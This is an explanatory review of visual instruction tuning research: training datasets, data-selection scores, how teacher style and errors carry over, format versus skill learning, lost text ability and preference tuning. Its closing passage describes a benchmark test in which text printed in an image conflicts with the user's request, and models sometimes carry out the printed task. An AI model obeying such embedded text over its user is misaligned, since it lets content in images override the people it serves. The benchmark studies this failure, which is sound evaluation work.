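FineVision was the largest of its kind when Hugging Face released it in September 2025. It merges more than 200 public sources into 24.3 million examples with 17.3 million images. Anthropic's Claude helped write the programs that converted each source into conversations, and people reviewed the programs and checked samples of the output.

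About 8.4 million of the examples, or a third, contain only text, and half of those come from one dataset, OpenOrca. Two subsets with long answers, one of documents and one of object detection, make up about 12% of the examples but 54% of the answer tokens. If training weights every token equally, these two subsets provide more than half of the terms in the loss.

Wiedmann and colleagues removed damaged files, malformed text and unsafe content, and looked for near-duplicate images. They also checked the images against those in 66 benchmarks and found close matches for 1.02%, compared with 2.15% to 3.05% in three older collections. The published collection includes the matching images, so users who want an uncontaminated test have to remove them.

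A small model with 460 million parameters averaged 49.6% on 11 benchmarks when trained on FineVision, compared with 44.6% when trained on the best of the older collections. Removing pictures that matched test pictures lowered the FineVision score by 1.6 points and the others by 2.7 to 3.7, so leaked test pictures don't explain the lead. It is not known whether a much larger model would benefit as much.

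There is no published figure for how much of FineVision is model-generated, and the share is hard to define when models also helped reword human labels. Some subsets are clearly model-generated, including LLaVA's original examples, LVIS-Instruct4V and about a million captions from DenseFusion, which combines several vision models. Openly available models generated all of the roughly 12 million examples in MAmmoTH-VL-Instruct.

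Models also wrote most of the responses in Honey-Data-15M, which Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2025) present in *Bee*. They started with about 24 million examples from existing collections, including MAmmoTH-VL and PixMo, and reduced them to 15 million.

1. Remove an example only if both its picture and its instruction duplicate those of another.
2. Discard tiny pictures, repeated text and instructions that don't fit the picture. For the last check they used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model, which would reject a request to solve a function problem if the picture showed only oranges.
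3. Have Qwen2.5-VL rewrite short answers as step-by-step explanations, after deleting phrases like "Answer directly" from the instruction. Tasks such as reading text and detecting objects skip this step.
4. Compare the conclusion with the original answer. If they disagree, a stronger proprietary model writes a longer solution, and if that also disagrees, discard the example.

About 12.1 million examples have short explanations and 2.9 million have long ones. In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues compared 1.2 million raw examples with 960,000 filtered ones. Filtering alone improved the results, and adding the explanations improved them further, particularly on mathematics and charts.

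The comparison in step four requires a factual answer to match the original exactly, but a description only has to agree with it in theme and meaning, so an invented detail could survive. The comparison also treats the original label as correct. If the label is wrong and both models answer correctly, the pipeline discards a good example.

### Choosing which examples to keep

The best examples in a large collection can be hard to identify. Wiedmann and colleagues had two Qwen models rate every question and answer in FineVision from 1 to 5 on formatting, relevance, dependence on the picture, and how well the picture and question matched. Training only on highly rated examples generally worked no better than training on the whole collection.

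Hong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DICS*, measure how much the parts of an example help a model to predict one another. For a picture I, an instruction x and a response y, the first score is

VIC = exp[L(y | x) − L(y | x, I)]

Here L is the average loss per token, with words such as "the" and "of" counting a tenth as much as nouns and verbs. Suppose the loss on a response is 1.2 without the picture and 0.5 with it. VIC is then exp(0.7), or about 2, so the picture roughly doubles the probability of a typical token in the response. If the picture makes no difference, VIC is 1.

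A second score measures whether the response fits its instruction, by having the model guess the instruction:

RIC = exp[L(x | I) − L(x | y, I)]

A vague response such as "This is an image" could follow almost any question, so it barely helps predict the instruction and RIC stays near 1. If the response lowers the loss on the instruction from 2.0 to 1.8, RIC is exp(0.2), or about 1.22. The final score is the smaller of the two scores, here 1.22, so a high value on one can't make up for a low value on the other.

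To keep a quarter of the data, Hong and colleagues take the top half by score, then repeatedly pick the example in that half least similar to those already chosen, until they have picked half of them. This leaves about 166,000 of the 665,000 examples for LLaVA-1.5. The next table shows average results on 12 benchmarks as a percentage of the result with the full dataset. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored the examples in each case.

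| Model trained | Random quarter | DICS quarter |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 96.7% | 101.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 99.9% | 101.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100.2% | 101.3% |

The selected quarter slightly outperforms the full dataset for all three models. But a random quarter does nearly as well as the full dataset, or marginally better for Qwen2-VL. A quarter of the data is therefore enough in large part because the full dataset is redundant, and careful selection adds between one and five points over random selection.

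Hong and colleagues also assembled six million open examples and used them to train InternVL3-8B. Training on a quarter of this set gave 101.5% of the full set's result, and training on 85% of it, or 5.1 million examples, gave 103.1%. The model trained on 5.1 million examples reached 94.5% of the official model's result, which took 21.7 million examples. They did not compare these subsets with randomly selected ones, so some of the gain may not depend on the selection score.

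On eight A100 chips, scoring and choosing the data took about 12 hours and training on the selected quarter took two, compared with 15 hours for training on everything. A random quarter would need no scoring. The method saves more time when several models can use the same selection, as in the table.

The VIC score is a rough guide to quality. When Hong and colleagues had people rate 750 examples from 1 to 5, low-scoring examples averaged 2.58 and high-scoring ones 3.17, and the rank correlation between ratings and scores was only 0.27. Replacing the image with an unrelated one lowered the score in 89% of cases. Inserting factual errors into the response lowered it in only 78%, so selecting data by score would still let some false responses through.

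The method may also remove useful text-only data. It gives examples without a picture a fixed score of 1, which is below the median of 1.28 for the middle group in the rating study. Selecting from the top half would therefore probably exclude nearly all of LLaVA-1.5's 40,000 text-only conversations. The benchmarks focus on pictures, so they probably wouldn't reveal any resulting loss of language skills.

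### What a writer model passes on

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the given response whether or not it is correct, so a model can learn its teacher's habits along with the task, most visibly in style. A few hand-written examples set the style of LLaVA's 158,000 responses. FineVision now includes almost all of those responses, along with about 646,000 examples from ALLaVA, a dataset written with GPT-4V. A model trained on FineVision today therefore still partly learns the style of OpenAI's 2023 models.

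Errors can be passed on in the same way. Du and colleagues found invented objects in GPT-4's first drafts despite careful prompts, so they added a check by ChatGPT. But ChatGPT also saw only the annotations, so it couldn't catch a false claim about something they left out. In Honey-Data-15M, Qwen2.5-VL models both write and check the short explanations, so mistakes may go unnoticed if the models share them. Xu and colleagues argue that adding more GPT-4 data introduces hallucination and bias.

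*Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* (2026) argues that generated data can be no better than the teacher's knowledge of the field, which limits the data's value in specialised areas such as medicine. That seems right when the teacher works alone, but reliable human labels can correct its errors. Honey-Data-15M compares generated answers with the original ones to do this.

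Much less is known about how many of a teacher's refusals end up in these datasets. If GPT-4V declines to identify a person in a photograph, developers can keep the refusal as a training response or drop the example. Common quality filters probably tend to drop it, though developers may not intend this. A stock refusal barely addresses the question and hardly depends on the picture, so it should score poorly on both parts of DICS. It would also fail the comparison with an original answer in Honey-Data-15M.

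## Does the tuning teach new skills or a way of answering?

Visual instruction tuning could improve a model's responses in two ways. It may mainly teach the format, so that a model that already recognises what is in a picture learns to report it at the length and in the style users want. Or it may teach the backbone to read visual tokens, so that the model extracts more information from the picture. Learning the format should take few examples, while learning to read images should take many varied ones.

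### LLaVA with and without instruction tuning

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of their data on 30 COCO photographs. They had GPT-4 write three questions about each photograph, one of each type in the training data, using the same procedure that produced that data. The resulting 90-question test is called LLaVA-Bench (COCO) and is scored in four steps.

1. The tested model answers the question from the photograph.
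2. Text-only GPT-4 answers the same question from the captions and object boxes.
3. GPT-4 reads the question, the captions and boxes, and both answers. It rates each answer from 1 to 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.
4. The score is the tested model's rating as a percentage of the rating for GPT-4's own answer. If the ratings averaged 7.2 and 9, the score would be 80.

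| Instruction data | Conversation | Description | Reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Conversations only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 81.0 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Descriptions and reasoning | 81.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| All three types | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |

Training on conversations alone produced most of the gain. Adding about 1,150 descriptions and 7,700 reasoning examples raised the score by another 6.7 points, more than half of what the full description and reasoning sets added. The model trained without conversations also did better on conversational questions than the model trained only on conversations. The three types of data therefore don't seem to teach separate skills, and something they share, such as GPT-4's way of answering, may matter more.

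The scores are a seriously flawed measure of a model's visual ability. GPT-4 had no access to the photographs, so it couldn't confirm correct details missing from the captions or reliably catch invented ones. It also rated level of detail, which disadvantages models that give short, accurate captions.

GPT-4 also wrote the training data, the questions and the reference answers. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that language models used as judges favour models trained on data generated by the judge itself or by a model in the same family. Part of LLaVA's score of 85.1 may therefore reflect its resemblance to GPT-4.

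Liu and colleagues made a second test, LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), with 60 questions about 24 more varied images, including memes and paintings. People wrote a detailed description of each image for GPT-4 to use. LLaVA scored 67.3 and BLIP-2 38.1, but the gap depended heavily on the type of question.

| Model | Conversation | Description | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 54.6 | 29.1 | 32.9 |
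| LLaVA | 57.3 | 52.5 | 81.7 |

The two models were nearly equal on conversational questions. LLaVA's lead came from description and reasoning questions, which usually call for longer answers. This fits the idea that tuning mostly changed the format of the answers, although the models also have different backbones and connectors.

### What 1,000 GPT-4-written examples changed

Xu and colleagues used human-labelled and generated data in separate training stages. They started with a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-type model whose connector had already been trained on captions. They trained it for one pass over Vision-Flan's 187 human-labelled tasks to produce Vision-Flan Base, then on 1,000 random examples from LLaVA's GPT-4-written data to produce Vision-Flan Chat. The second stage took 128 updates, or about eight passes over the examples if each update used 64 of them.

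In the next table, MM-Bench is a broad multiple-choice test.

| Model | MM-Bench | MME | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 45.0 | 936.3 | 32.4 | – |
| Vision-Flan Base | 69.8 | 1537.8 | 38.5 | 33.4 |
| Vision-Flan Chat | 67.6 | 1490.6 | 78.3 | 38.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 66.7 | 1531.3 | 70.7 | 35.4 |

The human-labelled examples raised the MM-Bench score by 24.8 points but the LLaVA-Bench score by only 6.1. Adding 1,000 examples written by GPT-4 raised LLaVA-Bench by 39.8 points and slightly lowered MM-Bench. A thousand examples can't teach a model much about images in general, so these results are strong evidence that the generated data mainly changed how the model answered. Vision-Flan Base had learned from academic datasets to answer in a few words, and GPT-4 rated such answers poorly.

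The improvement on MM-Vet is harder to interpret, because GPT-4 grades those answers for correctness instead of style. A longer answer is more likely to include the required fact, so the score could rise without any change in what the model recognises.

Large amounts of generated data didn't help more than small amounts. Xu and colleagues tried amounts from 100 to 158,000 examples. The LLaVA-Bench score peaked at 1,000 and then fell, and larger amounts also biased the model toward answering "yes". No amount improved Vision-Flan Base's score on MME. For the model without instruction tuning, 100 examples raised the MME score, but further examples didn't raise it more.

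The order of training mattered too. When Xu and colleagues mixed the 1,000 generated examples into the human-labelled data instead of training on them last, the model scored 52.7 on LLaVA-Bench. The generated examples made up about 0.06% of that mixture, and nearly all the other data trained the model to answer briefly. Mixing in all 158,000 generated examples gave 63.9, still well below the 78.3 from training on 1,000 last. On MM-Vet the three models scored much closer together, at 36.6, 36.8 and 38.0, so they apparently differed more in how they answered than in the facts they could give.

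The model trained on a mixture containing 1,000 generated examples scored 1364.0 on MME, 174 points below Vision-Flan Base, although their training data were almost identical. So few examples are unlikely to lower the score that much. Unless the set-ups differed in some other way, MME scores may vary considerably between training runs, and the 47-point drop from Base to Chat may mean little.

### More tasks or more examples of each

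If human-labelled data teach skills, a wider range of tasks should help more than extra examples of the same tasks. Xu and colleagues tested this while keeping the total number of examples roughly constant.

| Approximate total | Tasks | Examples per task | MM-Bench | MME | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 58.3 | 723.9 | 81.0 |
| 100,000 | 187 | 500 | 58.8 | 1314.3 | 83.3 |
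| 200,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 58.8 | 897.3 | 83.4 |
| 200,000 | 187 | 1,000 | 63.5 | 1373.5 | 83.6 |

More tasks gave better results on every test in the table, even though the sets with 187 tasks were slightly smaller (187 × 500 is 93,500). But at 100,000 examples, the advantage was 590 points on MME and only half a point on MM-Bench.

The model scored 936.3 on MME before any instruction tuning. Training on ten tasks lowered that score but raised its MM-Bench score by 13 points. MME is scored by matching the text of the answer, so a model can lose points for answering in the wrong form. This can't fully explain the drop, because POPE also uses yes-or-no questions and text matching, and the ten-task model did well on it. The model may have lost abilities that its ten tasks didn't exercise. A different ten tasks might have given quite different results.

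The choice of examples within Vision-Flan matters as well. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Question Really Matter?*, had a frozen Qwen2.5-VL model judge whether each answer was valid, once with the question and once without it. For an image I, a question Q and an answer A, their score is

CVS = log [P(yes | I, Q, A) / P(yes | I, A)]

If adding the question raises the probability of "yes" from 0.3 to 0.9, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A rise from 0.6 to 0.75 gives a score of about 0.22. Sun and colleagues kept examples for which the question made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely, then chose those with the lowest scores. LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on 10% of the examples, chosen this way, reached 103.5% of the result from training on the full dataset. With 15%, it reached 104.8%. Choosing the examples with the highest scores gave worse results than choosing at random.

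Sun and colleagues argue that high-scoring examples can be answered from language habits, so they teach little about reading images. But both judgements they compare include the picture, so the score doesn't directly measure whether an example needs it. Selecting low-scoring examples may also favour answers that make sense on their own, such as "The class of the organism in the image is Magnoliopsida", over answers like "Yes" that are impossible to judge without the question. The selected examples could therefore differ from the rest in format as well as in what they teach about images.

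### Training the connector or the backbone

To find out where the improvement happens, Xu and colleagues repeated the Vision-Flan training with different parts of the model frozen.

| Trained parts | MM-Bench | MME | LLaVA-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.0 | 936.3 | 32.4 | 51.9 |
| Connector only | 52.4 | 1107.3 | 39.1 | 83.3 |
| Backbone only | 69.2 | 1495.5 | 39.3 | 85.6 |
| Both | 69.8 | 1537.8 | 38.5 | 85.9 |

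Training the backbone alone did almost as well as training both parts. Training the connector alone produced less than a third of the gain on MM-Bench and MME. Xu and colleagues conclude that the connector has already learned most of what it needs from captions, and that instruction tuning mainly helps the backbone understand visual features.

They supported this by putting the original connector back into the finished models. Vision-Flan Base kept 68.0 of its 69.8 points on MM-Bench, and Vision-Flan Chat kept 73.8 of its 78.3 on LLaVA-Bench. The connector's parameters before and after tuning also had a correlation above 0.99. The swap is better evidence than the correlation, because fine-tuning usually changes parameters only slightly, even when it changes a model's behaviour a lot.

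On POPE, by contrast, training only the connector achieved 92% of the gain from training both parts. It raised the score from 51.9, about what random guessing would give, to 83.3. Once the connector had adapted to the task, the frozen backbone could therefore use visual tokens to judge whether an object was present. MM-Bench's wider range of questions apparently required more than adapting the connector.

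The experiment also doesn't fully separate better reading from better formatting. The backbone has about 400 times as many parameters as the connector and controls the wording of the answer, so training it can improve both. MM-Bench is the best evidence here for better reading. GPT-4 judges whether each answer is correct, so an unusual format should lower the score less.

Both explanations can be right because each best fits a different kind of data. Human-labelled tasks greatly improved benchmark scores but left the answers short. GPT-4-written examples made the answers longer and more conversational without improving those scores. LLaVA's original dataset contained only GPT-4-written examples, so its clearest effect was, unsurprisingly, on how the model answered.

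### Tests on newer models

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, reduced the effect of answer format by extracting the intended answer from whatever text a model wrote. They sorted five million image-text examples into 1.8 million on perception, 0.6 million on reasoning and 2.6 million others. Before tuning, they removed half or all of the perception or reasoning examples.

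Removing perception examples lowered scores most on reading text and charts and on general questions about images. Removing reasoning examples had only modest effects, even on tests that need reasoning. In related experiments, using more code, mathematics and science in the backbone's text pretraining improved visual reasoning with all three vision encoders tested. Han and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning comes mainly from text pretraining, while perception depends more on instruction tuning.

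This supports the view that tuning teaches a real skill, but the comparison is uneven because there were three times as many perception examples as reasoning examples, and nothing replaced the ones removed. Some of the larger loss may come from training on less data.

Fu and Bonnen (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, also trained the encoder, connector and backbone separately. Training the backbone brought the largest improvements and did the most to correct language biases in multiple-choice answers and improve the model's attention to the image. They call the backbone the main bottleneck in interpreting visual information. However, a bias toward certain answer choices is partly a matter of format, so their results include changes in both visual skill and way of answering.

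A frozen backbone can nevertheless represent some of the meaning of visual tokens. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) trained only the connector for nine combinations of encoder and language model, then compared the visual tokens at each layer of the backbone with the internal vectors for words in about three million captions. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five closest words fitted the part of the picture each token came from. Most visual tokens were interpretable by this test in every combination, and the average across 15 models, some of them ready-made, was 68%. Two older methods gave 32% and 24%, so earlier research had probably underestimated how much meaning the tokens carry.

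But a model with meaningful tokens may not use them well. The nine models' captions averaged 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct. Qwen2-VL had much more training of several kinds, so we can't attribute the gap to instruction tuning alone.

Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, examined what tuning changes inside the backbone. They gave models a question with either an image or a caption of the same image, and compared the resulting internal vectors. For each of N image prompts, they found the most similar other image prompt, then looked up its rank r among the neighbours of the corresponding caption prompt. Their measure is

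Δ = (2 / N²) · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)

With 3,000 prompts, Δ is about 0.0007 if the nearest neighbour is always the same for images and captions, and about 1 if the two are unrelated, since the average rank is then about 1,500. After instruction tuning, Δ was lower in the middle layers, so an image and its caption had more similar effects there. The tuning seems to connect visual features to concepts that the backbone had already learned from text.

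Palacios and colleagues then limited tuning to those middle layers of the backbone. The next table gives average scores as a percentage of those from full tuning.

| Model | Middle layers only | Other layers only |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 100.4% | 98.0% |

Tuning the middle layers had a larger advantage on tests where removing the image lowered models' scores more. Later layers are more involved in turning an answer into output, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Tuning recovered nearly the full score even when these later layers were left unchanged, which suggests it does more than adjust the output format. But tuning the other layers also worked fairly well, so the ability doesn't depend on changing one particular region of the network.

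Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, found that the same training run both taught a model a skill and changed the format of its answers. They trained LLaVA-OneVision on five tasks in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text and reading clocks. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over three task orders.

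| Trained part | Gain on the task being learned | Change on eight other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Connector | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| Whole backbone | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Backbone's attention layers | +24.9 | −0.6 |

As in Vision-Flan, the backbone mattered far more than the connector. But the gap may be smaller in other models. With Qwen2.5-VL, training the encoder and connector together gained 12.1 points, while training the backbone gained 16.8.

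Many of the losses on other tests came from a change in how the model answered rather than from forgotten skills. After training on counting, the model used numbers more often in ordinary captions, such as "There are 2 photos in the photo." Across training steps and methods, this tendency had a correlation of 0.84 with the loss on other tests. Later training on a different task partly restored the lost scores.

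Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, largely avoided the problem. The model still learned to count and continued to write detailed captions.

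## Does a tuned model follow instructions better or worse than its backbone?

A model follows requests about images far better after visual instruction tuning. But on text-only tasks, the tuned model can be worse than its backbone at following exact instructions, such as those specifying a format, length or set of labels.

### Requests about images

Instruction tuning raised LLaVA's score on LLaVA-Bench (COCO) from 21.5 to 85.1, although scores on that test reflect similarity to GPT-4's style as well as compliance. LLaVA-1.5 offers clearer examples because some of its test prompts specify the form of the answer. In one conversation, Liu and colleagues asked the model whether an image of a man ironing on a vehicle was unusual. It gave one sentence when they requested a short sentence, and a paragraph when they then requested a detailed explanation.

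LLaVA-1.5 also followed format instructions that were not in its training data. VizWiz consists of questions from visually impaired people about photographs, some of which don't show enough to answer the question. When the prompt included an instruction to respond "Unanswerable" in such cases, the share of unanswerable questions the model handled correctly rose from 11.1% to 67.8%. When asked to give the details on a driving licence as JSON, the model used the right format but got a few values wrong.

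Some of this ability probably comes from the backbone, since the model could already give one-word answers on request before its second training stage.

### Exact instructions in text

*Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2025) compared tuned models with their backbones on nine text classification tasks, each with two possible labels. It varied the labels the prompt told the model to use. For film reviews, the three versions were as follows.

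- **Natural:** output "positive" for a positive review and "negative" for a negative one.
- **Neutral:** output "foo" or "bar".
- **Unnatural:** output "negative" for a positive review and "positive" for a negative one.

The unnatural version tests whether a model follows the prompt when its usual answer would be wrong.

The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the response's words that match the label) with recall (the share of the label's words that appear in the response):

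F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the right label is "positive", answering with that word alone gets an F1 of 1. "The movie review is positive" gets an F1 of 0.4, because its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.25 (the scoring drops "the" and counts four words). A model could therefore lose 60% of its score by giving the right answer in a full sentence.

Shiono and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5's design with two other chat models as backbones, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They fine-tuned these on LLaVA's generated data and on four new sets of 5,000 examples. GPT-4 wrote the new questions and answers from captions, some with format instructions from IFEval, a text benchmark whose instructions a program can check.

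| Training data | Input | Format instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's generated data | Picture | No |
| FOVIT | Picture | Yes |
| NoFOVIT | Picture | No |
| FOIT | Caption | Yes |
| NoFOIT | Caption | No |

F1 fell after fine-tuning in every case except Llama 2 trained on FOIT. It also fell with captions instead of pictures, so the drop doesn't require images. In one example, Llama 2 answered with the single word "positive", as instructed, but gave a full sentence after training on LLaVA's data or on either set without format instructions.

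Models trained on FOVIT scored higher than those trained on NoFOVIT. Adding the FOVIT examples to LLaVA's data, where they made up about 3% of the total, also raised F1 for both backbones. Scores improved even though 17 of 100 FOVIT examples checked by hand did not follow their own format instructions.

Recall helps to explain the improvement, because extra words don't affect it.

| Backbone | Recall, LLaVA data | Recall, LLaVA data + FOVIT |
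|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.9% | 67.4% |

For Llama 3.1, recall barely changed, so the gain in F1 came almost entirely from shorter answers. With FOVIT, Llama 2 also included the right label more often. Its recall without FOVIT was about what guessing between two one-word labels would give, so long answers can't have been its only problem. On LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), adding FOVIT lowered Llama 2's score by 1.0 point and raised Llama 3.1's by 3.6.

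This is narrow evidence about instruction following. Shiono and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only agreement with predefined labels. The test also included no images, and the main training set was LLaVA's original data, which lacks the format prompts of LLaVA-1.5.

### How answer length carries over

Response length is part of what a model learns from its training examples. Suppose a question x could come from a dataset with one-word answers or from one with full sentences. If a share q of the matching examples have short answers, the loss is lowest when

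p(short | x) = q

The probability of a short answer, q, then depends on the mix of datasets rather than on what the user wants. In LLaVA-1.5's training data, four question-answering datasets with short answers provide 244,000 examples, and LLaVA's longer responses provide 158,000. If the questions in both groups looked alike, q would be about 0.61. In practice, a model can partly tell the datasets apart by their wording.

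A format prompt f removes the ambiguity. If every short-answer example includes it and no conversation does, the best probabilities become p(short | x, f) = 1 and p(short | x) = 0. Liu and colleagues therefore added their request for a single word or phrase to the four datasets. For multiple-choice questions they requested the letter of an option, and for one captioning set they requested a single sentence. They added no prompt to LLaVA's own conversations.

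The prompts for MME, POPE and GQA include the same request for a word or phrase, so good scores on these benchmarks show that the model follows a format it was trained on. The "Unanswerable" and JSON examples are better evidence that it can follow new formats.

*Visual Instruction Tuning with Polite Flamingo* (2023) takes the opposite approach and changes the training responses. The paper reports that raw dataset annotations made a model's responses less polite, so it trains a second model to rewrite the annotations. This avoids the conflict between styles, but it may leave fewer training examples of the brief answers some users want.

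### Lost text ability

Two studies seem to disagree about how much general text ability a backbone loses. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) reports that "language helpfulness" fell from 55.53 for Vicuna-1.5-7B to 49.01 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaMA-2-Chat 7B averaged 51.4 on seven text benchmarks both before and after training with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe.

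The two averages measure different things. Zong and colleagues combine MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, with AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests.

| Backbone and tuned model | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.55 → 36.52 | 62.50 → 61.50 |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54.54 → 44.72 | 63.16 → 63.33 |
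| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B → MiniGPT-v2 | 45.31 → 41.43 | 37.00 → 38.67 |

MMLU accounts for more than 90% of the fall for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The open-ended score, which is closer to the usual meaning of "helpfulness", hardly changed. The MMLU loss is still serious, since random guessing scores 25%, but part of it could come from a change in how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

Lee and colleagues used neither test. Their seven benchmarks cover trivia, difficult reasoning, common sense, mathematics and multilingual tasks. The average was stable, but trivia rose by 2.9 points while difficult reasoning fell by 2.0, mathematics by 1.5 and a multilingual inference test by 1.7. The two studies are therefore compatible, and Lee and colleagues could have missed a drop in MMLU.

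The backbone probably matters too. MiniGPT-v2 has the same backbone as Lee and colleagues' model, and it lost only 3.9 points on MMLU, compared with 12.0 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. MiniGPT-v2 used LoRA, but LoRA is unlikely to be the main reason for the smaller loss, because a LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B still lost 11.0 points. MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-1.5-7B also had different training data.

*Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) supports this explanation. In its experiments, the loss of language reasoning depended more on the backbone than on the training data, and stronger backbones lost more. Common-sense reasoning sometimes improved. Zong and colleagues' results don't fully fit the pattern of stronger backbones losing more, since the larger Vicuna started with a higher MMLU score but lost slightly less.

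### Text-only data and preference tuning

One remedy is to include text-only conversations in visual instruction tuning. LLaVA-1.5's tuning data includes about 40,000 of them, or 6% of its examples. These conversations also seem to help the model reply in the user's language when discussing a picture, although all its visual instructions are in English.

LLaVA-1.5-13B lost some text ability despite these text-only conversations. Li, Lin and Pei (2024), in *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to text requests, some over several turns. It scored 5.99, while its backbone, Vicuna-1.5-13B, scored 6.57 and even the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna scored 6.17. The loss might have been larger without the text-only data. mPLUG-Owl2 was trained on far more text (518,000 of 1.23 million examples)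 and did well on text benchmarks, but its developers also changed the architecture.

Li and colleagues instead repaired the model after visual instruction tuning. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. If y⁺ is the better response, y⁻ the worse one, pθ the model in training and p₀ a frozen copy of the starting model, the loss for a pair is

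loss = −log σ(β · [log(pθ(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log(pθ(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻))])

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β, which they set to 0.1, controls how strongly changes from the starting model affect the loss. The loss starts at log 2, or 0.69, and falls as the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

They made the pairs in three steps.

1. LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote four answers to each of about 5,000 questions about pictures.
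2. Google's Gemini Pro rated every answer from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness.
3. The answer with the highest total became y⁺, and one that scored at least two points lower became y⁻.

They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on Gemini's answers to the same questions and on the best of LLaVA's own four answers.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MM-Vet | MM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
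| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 6.57 | 81.4 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5.99 | 79.3 | 36.3 | 67.4 |
| + SFT on Gemini's answers | 5.01 | 50.2 | 36.5 | 65.4 |
| + SFT on its own best answers | 6.22 | 74.9 | 38.0 | 67.6 |
| + DPO | 6.73 | 86.4 | 41.2 | 66.8 |

DPO raised both text scores above the backbone's, although every training question included an image. It also improved open-ended answers about images (MM-Vet) and lowered the score on multiple-choice questions (MM-Bench) by only 0.6 points. With preferences from the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5's MT-Bench score from 5.87 to 6.23, just above its backbone's 6.17.

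Training on Gemini's answers made text performance much worse. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate eight times that of DPO, which might have contributed. But training on the model's own best answers at the same high rate improved the MT-Bench score, so the source of the answers evidently mattered.

Another experiment suggests that the preferences explain only part of DPO's gain. Li and colleagues swapped the better and worse responses in a random share of the pairs. With half the pairs swapped, the labels carry no information about which response is better, yet the model scored 6.26, more than a third of the way from 5.99 to 6.73. With three quarters swapped, it scored 5.99. Li and colleagues interpret the decline as evidence that Gemini's ratings are reliable, but the result at 50% suggests that some of the gain came from elsewhere or from variation between runs.

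When they also added an irrelevant photograph to each MT-Bench prompt, LLaVA-1.5's score fell only slightly, to 5.92, and the DPO model's to 6.63. InstructBLIP scored 4.73, well below the 6.17 that Vicuna-1.5-7B scored without a picture. InstructBLIP's backbone is an older Vicuna, but it was frozen during instruction tuning, so the visual tokens themselves may have disrupted its answers. Freezing the backbone may not be enough to preserve instruction following when the input includes a picture.

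*Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* proposes countering this degradation by merging model parameters, which requires no further training. Developers can adjust the merge to favour either language or visual reasoning.

### Instruction following in 2026

Format errors remain a problem in 2026. *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes models that interpret an exam question's image correctly but lose marks for long answers or inconsistent formatting. Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) observe the same problem in *MM-IFEval-Pro* on general benchmarks, where a program may fail to extract a correct answer from a response in the wrong format.

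Xiao and colleagues' benchmark covers a much wider range of instructions than label agreement. It has 52 types of constraint in English and Chinese, with an average of three per request, and a program checks whether each constraint is met. They kept a request only if a vision-language model's answer met all of its constraints. This removes contradictory requests but also feasible ones that the model failed, so the benchmark may understate how often models fail hard requests.

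The benchmark also tests whether a model follows the user's instruction when text in the picture conflicts with it. The picture shows a printed task, such as a problem to solve, and the user asks only for a transcription. A response passes if its normalized edit distance from the printed text is below 0.1, which allows roughly one wrong character in ten. Xiao and colleagues found that current models can get distracted and carry out the printed task, even when it is plainly visible. A failure could also mean that the model misread the text, though clear printing makes this less likely.

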